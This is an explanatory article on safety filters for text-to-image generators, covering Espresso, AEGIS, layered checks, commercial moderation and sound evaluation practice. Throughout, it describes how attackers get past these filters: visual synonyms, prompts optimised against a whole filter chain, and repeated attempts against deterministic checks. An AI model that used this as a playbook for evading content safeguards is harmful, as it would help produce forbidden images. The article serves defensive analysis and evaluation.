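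The method did much worse when Huang and colleagues tested it on FLUX.1, a newer generator. Attacks that used visual synonyms for nudity succeeded 82 percent of the time with the method and 85 percent without it. Huang and colleagues also argue that training an encoder to suppress a wide range of terms can make it worse at processing ordinary language.

### Comparing a picture with two concepts

Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each picture only with forbidden concepts. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) adds a permitted concept for each forbidden one and blocks a picture if it is closer to the forbidden concept than to the permitted one. The permitted concept for a particular cartoon character is its broader category, such as "robot", and for violence it is an opposite, "peaceful".

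If "cat" is forbidden and "animal" permitted, the filter's confidence that a picture x is forbidden is

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 [S(x, cat) − S(x, animal)])),

and it blocks the picture if g is above 0.5. A picture that scores 0.24 on "cat" and 0.22 on "animal" gets a confidence of 0.88.

Subtracting a picture's score for one concept from its score for the other also corrects for pictures that score higher than others with all texts, as long as the extra amount is the same for both concepts.

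The permitted concept must be chosen carefully. Das and colleagues first considered "clothed" as the opposite of nudity, but the filter blocked acceptable pictures that showed only a little skin, so they used "clean" instead. They also trained the filter on only ten prompts of each kind to move the two concepts further apart.

On pictures from I2P prompts, the filter missed 14 percent for nudity, 20 percent for violence, 42 percent for hateful content and 53 percent for disturbing content. An earlier classifier missed 39, 90, 100 and 89 percent for the same categories. Some I2P prompts are harmless, so the true miss rates may be lower. The new filter's false-alarm rates on ordinary captions were between 1 and 8 percent. Against several adaptive attacks, its miss rate ranged from zero to 70 percent, depending on the attack and the type of content.

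### What the robustness guarantee covers

Das and colleagues also proved that small changes to a picture's embedding can't reverse a correct decision to block it. If m is the amount by which g exceeds 0.5, the decision holds as long as the change is no longer than

2m / (100 + 2m)

times the length of the embedding. For the cat picture, m is 0.38 and the limit is 0.76 percent, which corresponds to a turn of at most 0.43 degrees. Since m can't exceed 0.5, the guarantee never covers a change of more than about 1 percent.

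The filter may withstand larger changes, because the proof uses the worst possible rate of change throughout. If the embeddings of "cat" and "animal" have a cosine similarity of 0.75, it takes a turn of at least 1.6 degrees to make the cat picture's two scores equal, nearly four times what the guarantee covers. Das and colleagues call their bound loose for a similar reason. Acceptable and unacceptable pictures in their data were at least 7 units apart, while their guarantee covered changes of less than 0.15.

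The proof also assumes that an attacker can alter the picture's embedding directly, whereas a real user can only change the prompt. A new prompt usually produces a new picture, whose embedding can easily differ from the old one by more than 1 percent. The guarantee therefore covers very few rewordings, and an operator shouldn't rely on it to stop people from evading the filter with small changes to a prompt.

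### Steering the generator

AEGIS acts while the generator is producing an image. Huang and colleagues compared the generator's activity for explicit prompts, visual synonyms and harmless controls. The runs with visual synonyms resembled the harmless ones at first and the explicit ones later. A few attention heads, which are parallel units inside the attention layers, accounted for this shift.

The defence monitors those heads. When a head's output is too similar to the forbidden content, the defence pushes the output away from that content. The defence still uses a similarity threshold, but applies it to the activity that forms the picture. In terms of the angle θ from the previous section, the direction that lowers the score should lie close to the direction that removes the cat, so it becomes harder to lower the score without removing the cat.

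On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack success rate was zero for visual synonyms of violence, 3 percent for those of nudity, and at most 9 percent for other kinds of prompts, which the researchers hadn't used to find the heads. The average time per picture rose from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds. In an adaptive test, the researchers optimised prompts to reduce activity in the monitored heads. Activity fell, but the prompts drifted far from the original request, and almost none of the pictures showed the forbidden content. An attacker with a different objective might still do better.

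The results were much weaker on FLUX.1, where the attack success rate for nudity ranged from 7 to 48 percent across four sets of prompts, compared with 37 to 86 percent without protection. This comparison is rough because the protected and unprotected rates may come from different samples. Most of the percentages for the protected generator are consistent with a sample of 67 prompts, but those for the unprotected one aren't.

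The operator also needs access to the generator's internals and must find the relevant heads again for each new model. The same access allows other designs, such as *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), which monitors the partly generated image and redraws only the parts that look unsafe.

### The arithmetic of layers

Every one of these safeguards misses something. *DiSCO* (2026), which presents a prompt-rewriting defence, uses the term "residual adversarial outputs" for forbidden pictures that pass all of a system's safeguards. Operators try to reduce these outputs by combining several checks.

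Suppose three checks each miss 30 percent of forbidden requests. If their misses are independent, the share that passes all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. The general rule is

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if each check does as well on the requests that earlier checks missed as on the others. Otherwise, three checks that each miss 30 percent of requests could together miss anywhere from 0 to 30 percent.

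A shared weakness can bring the combined miss rate close to the top of that range. Suppose a fifth of the requests describe a cat without naming it, and all three checks miss every one. Each check also misses 12.5 percent of the remaining requests, independently of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 30 percent. Together, the three checks miss 20.2 percent of all requests, more than seven times the 2.7 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

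The product also applies only to requests drawn at random from the test set, but an attacker chooses the prompt. If the checks are deterministic, a prompt crafted to evade all three will get through every time. Even an attacker limited to independent attempts, each with a 2.7 percent chance of success, has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, tested a complete chain of this kind, with a checker on the prompt, a generator trained to avoid unsafe content and a checker on the finished picture. They optimised each prompt against the whole chain and reported two attack success rates, ASR-1 and ASR-4. In the usual definition, given by Mustafa and colleagues, ASR-N is the share of prompts for which at least one of N pictures passes every check and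 shows forbidden content. ASR-1 was 22.0 percent and ASR-4 was 52.5 percent.

Three independent checks would each have to miss about 60 percent of pictures to let 22 percent through all three. If every picture had the same independent 22 percent chance of success, 63 percent of prompts would succeed with at least one of their four pictures. The measured figure is 52.5 percent, so some prompts probably succeed repeatedly while others almost never do.

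Layers of filtering are therefore most useful when they fail on different requests. A word list and a text classifier may both miss a description that avoids the name, while a checker that examines the generated picture could still recognise the cat. A second prompt filter built on the same encoder is likely to help less. Each layer also adds false alarms. Three independent checks that each block 5 percent of harmless requests together block 14.3 percent.

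### What companies use now

The most detailed recent account of a commercial system is OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which describes the language-model checks mentioned at the start. It calls the first step "LLM-based policy checks", while the April card for the previous version called it "safety classifiers". The September card mentions neither a keyword list nor a similarity threshold, though a short public document could leave out such details. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

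The overall failure rate in the September card is about 1 percent, but results differ greatly by subject. Of the prompts designed to produce sexual images, 10.4 percent led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 89.1 percent, and 0.52 percent led to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For prompts about wrongdoing, the figures were 86.9, 10.2 and 2.86 percent. Among prompts that didn't lead to a safe picture, fewer than 1 in 100 got through for sexual content, but about 1 in 5 did for wrongdoing. Wrongdoing may be harder to judge because it often depends on what the picture is for, while rules about nudity mostly concern what the picture shows.

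Runway, best known for video, also runs classifiers on both the user's input and the finished video (McDowell, 2026, *Moderation in Real Time*). For live video, which users watch as it is generated, Runway designed a system that scans frames during the stream and stops the stream if it finds a problem. A final check covers the whole video before anyone can download it, because frames that look harmless separately can add up to something forbidden.

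Both companies examine the output as well as the prompt, though documents from two companies can't show what the whole industry does.

### What may not carry over from older models

Most of the experiments on filters used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Das and colleagues tested their filter only with version 1.4, and Mustafa and colleagues used the same version to compare ordinary rephrasing with automated search. The weaker results for AEGIS on FLUX.1 show how much changing the generator can affect results.

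Exact thresholds, query counts and success rates are the least likely to carry over to other systems, because they depend on the encoder, the generator and the other checks. Success rates could be higher or lower elsewhere. Newer generators follow indirect descriptions better, so a prompt that avoids the word "cat" is more likely to produce a picture of a cat. But the best commercial services have stronger checks after the prompt filter, so a rewording that passes the filter is less likely to produce a picture that reaches the user.

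Newer services also accept pictures as input. Someone can upload a photograph of a cat and type "put this on a sofa". The text contains nothing to block, so changing the text filter's threshold would not help. OpenAI's system therefore analyses the picture and the text together.

The geometry of thresholds and decision boundaries should carry over, because it doesn't depend on a particular generator.

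### What a credible evaluation reports

A good evaluation includes adaptive tests. Das and colleagues assume by default that attackers know about the defence, and call attackers who don't "naïve". They adapted older attacks to each defence before testing it. The results of such tests are easier to interpret if the evaluation also states what the attacker knew, how many queries they could make and how many pictures they got per prompt. A fixed test is still useful for comparing versions of one system, as in OpenAI's card.

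Evaluations should report a filter's false-alarm rate alongside the attack success rate, with both measured at the same settings. They should test for false alarms on ordinary prompts and on harmless prompts that resemble forbidden requests. Das and colleagues used 200 ordinary captions, so their 1 percent false-alarm rate means about two pictures. They left pictures close to the decision boundary for future work. Huang and colleagues tested AEGIS on harmless look-alikes, such as chopped tomatoes, which can look like blood.

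An evaluation of safeguards that change the picture must also measure picture quality. When Huang and colleagues applied their intervention to randomly chosen attention heads, the attack success rate was at most 1 percent, as low as or lower than with the right heads. But this ruined the pictures, and FID, which measures how much a set of pictures differs from a reference set, rose from 69 to 260 in the nudity test.

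An evaluation must measure success by the generated picture, with people labelling at least a sample to check the automatic judge. It must also run the same prompts without the filter as a baseline. For a system with several layers, it should report the result for the whole chain and each layer's miss rate on the requests that earlier layers let through.

Finally, the number of prompts limits how much a low rate can prove. OpenAI's card reports that no forbidden pictures about extremism got through, but its percentages for that subject are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. Even if 7 percent of such prompts succeeded in general, a test that small would show no successes about one time in twenty. To support a claim that fewer than 1 percent succeed, a test would need about 300 prompts, none of them successful.
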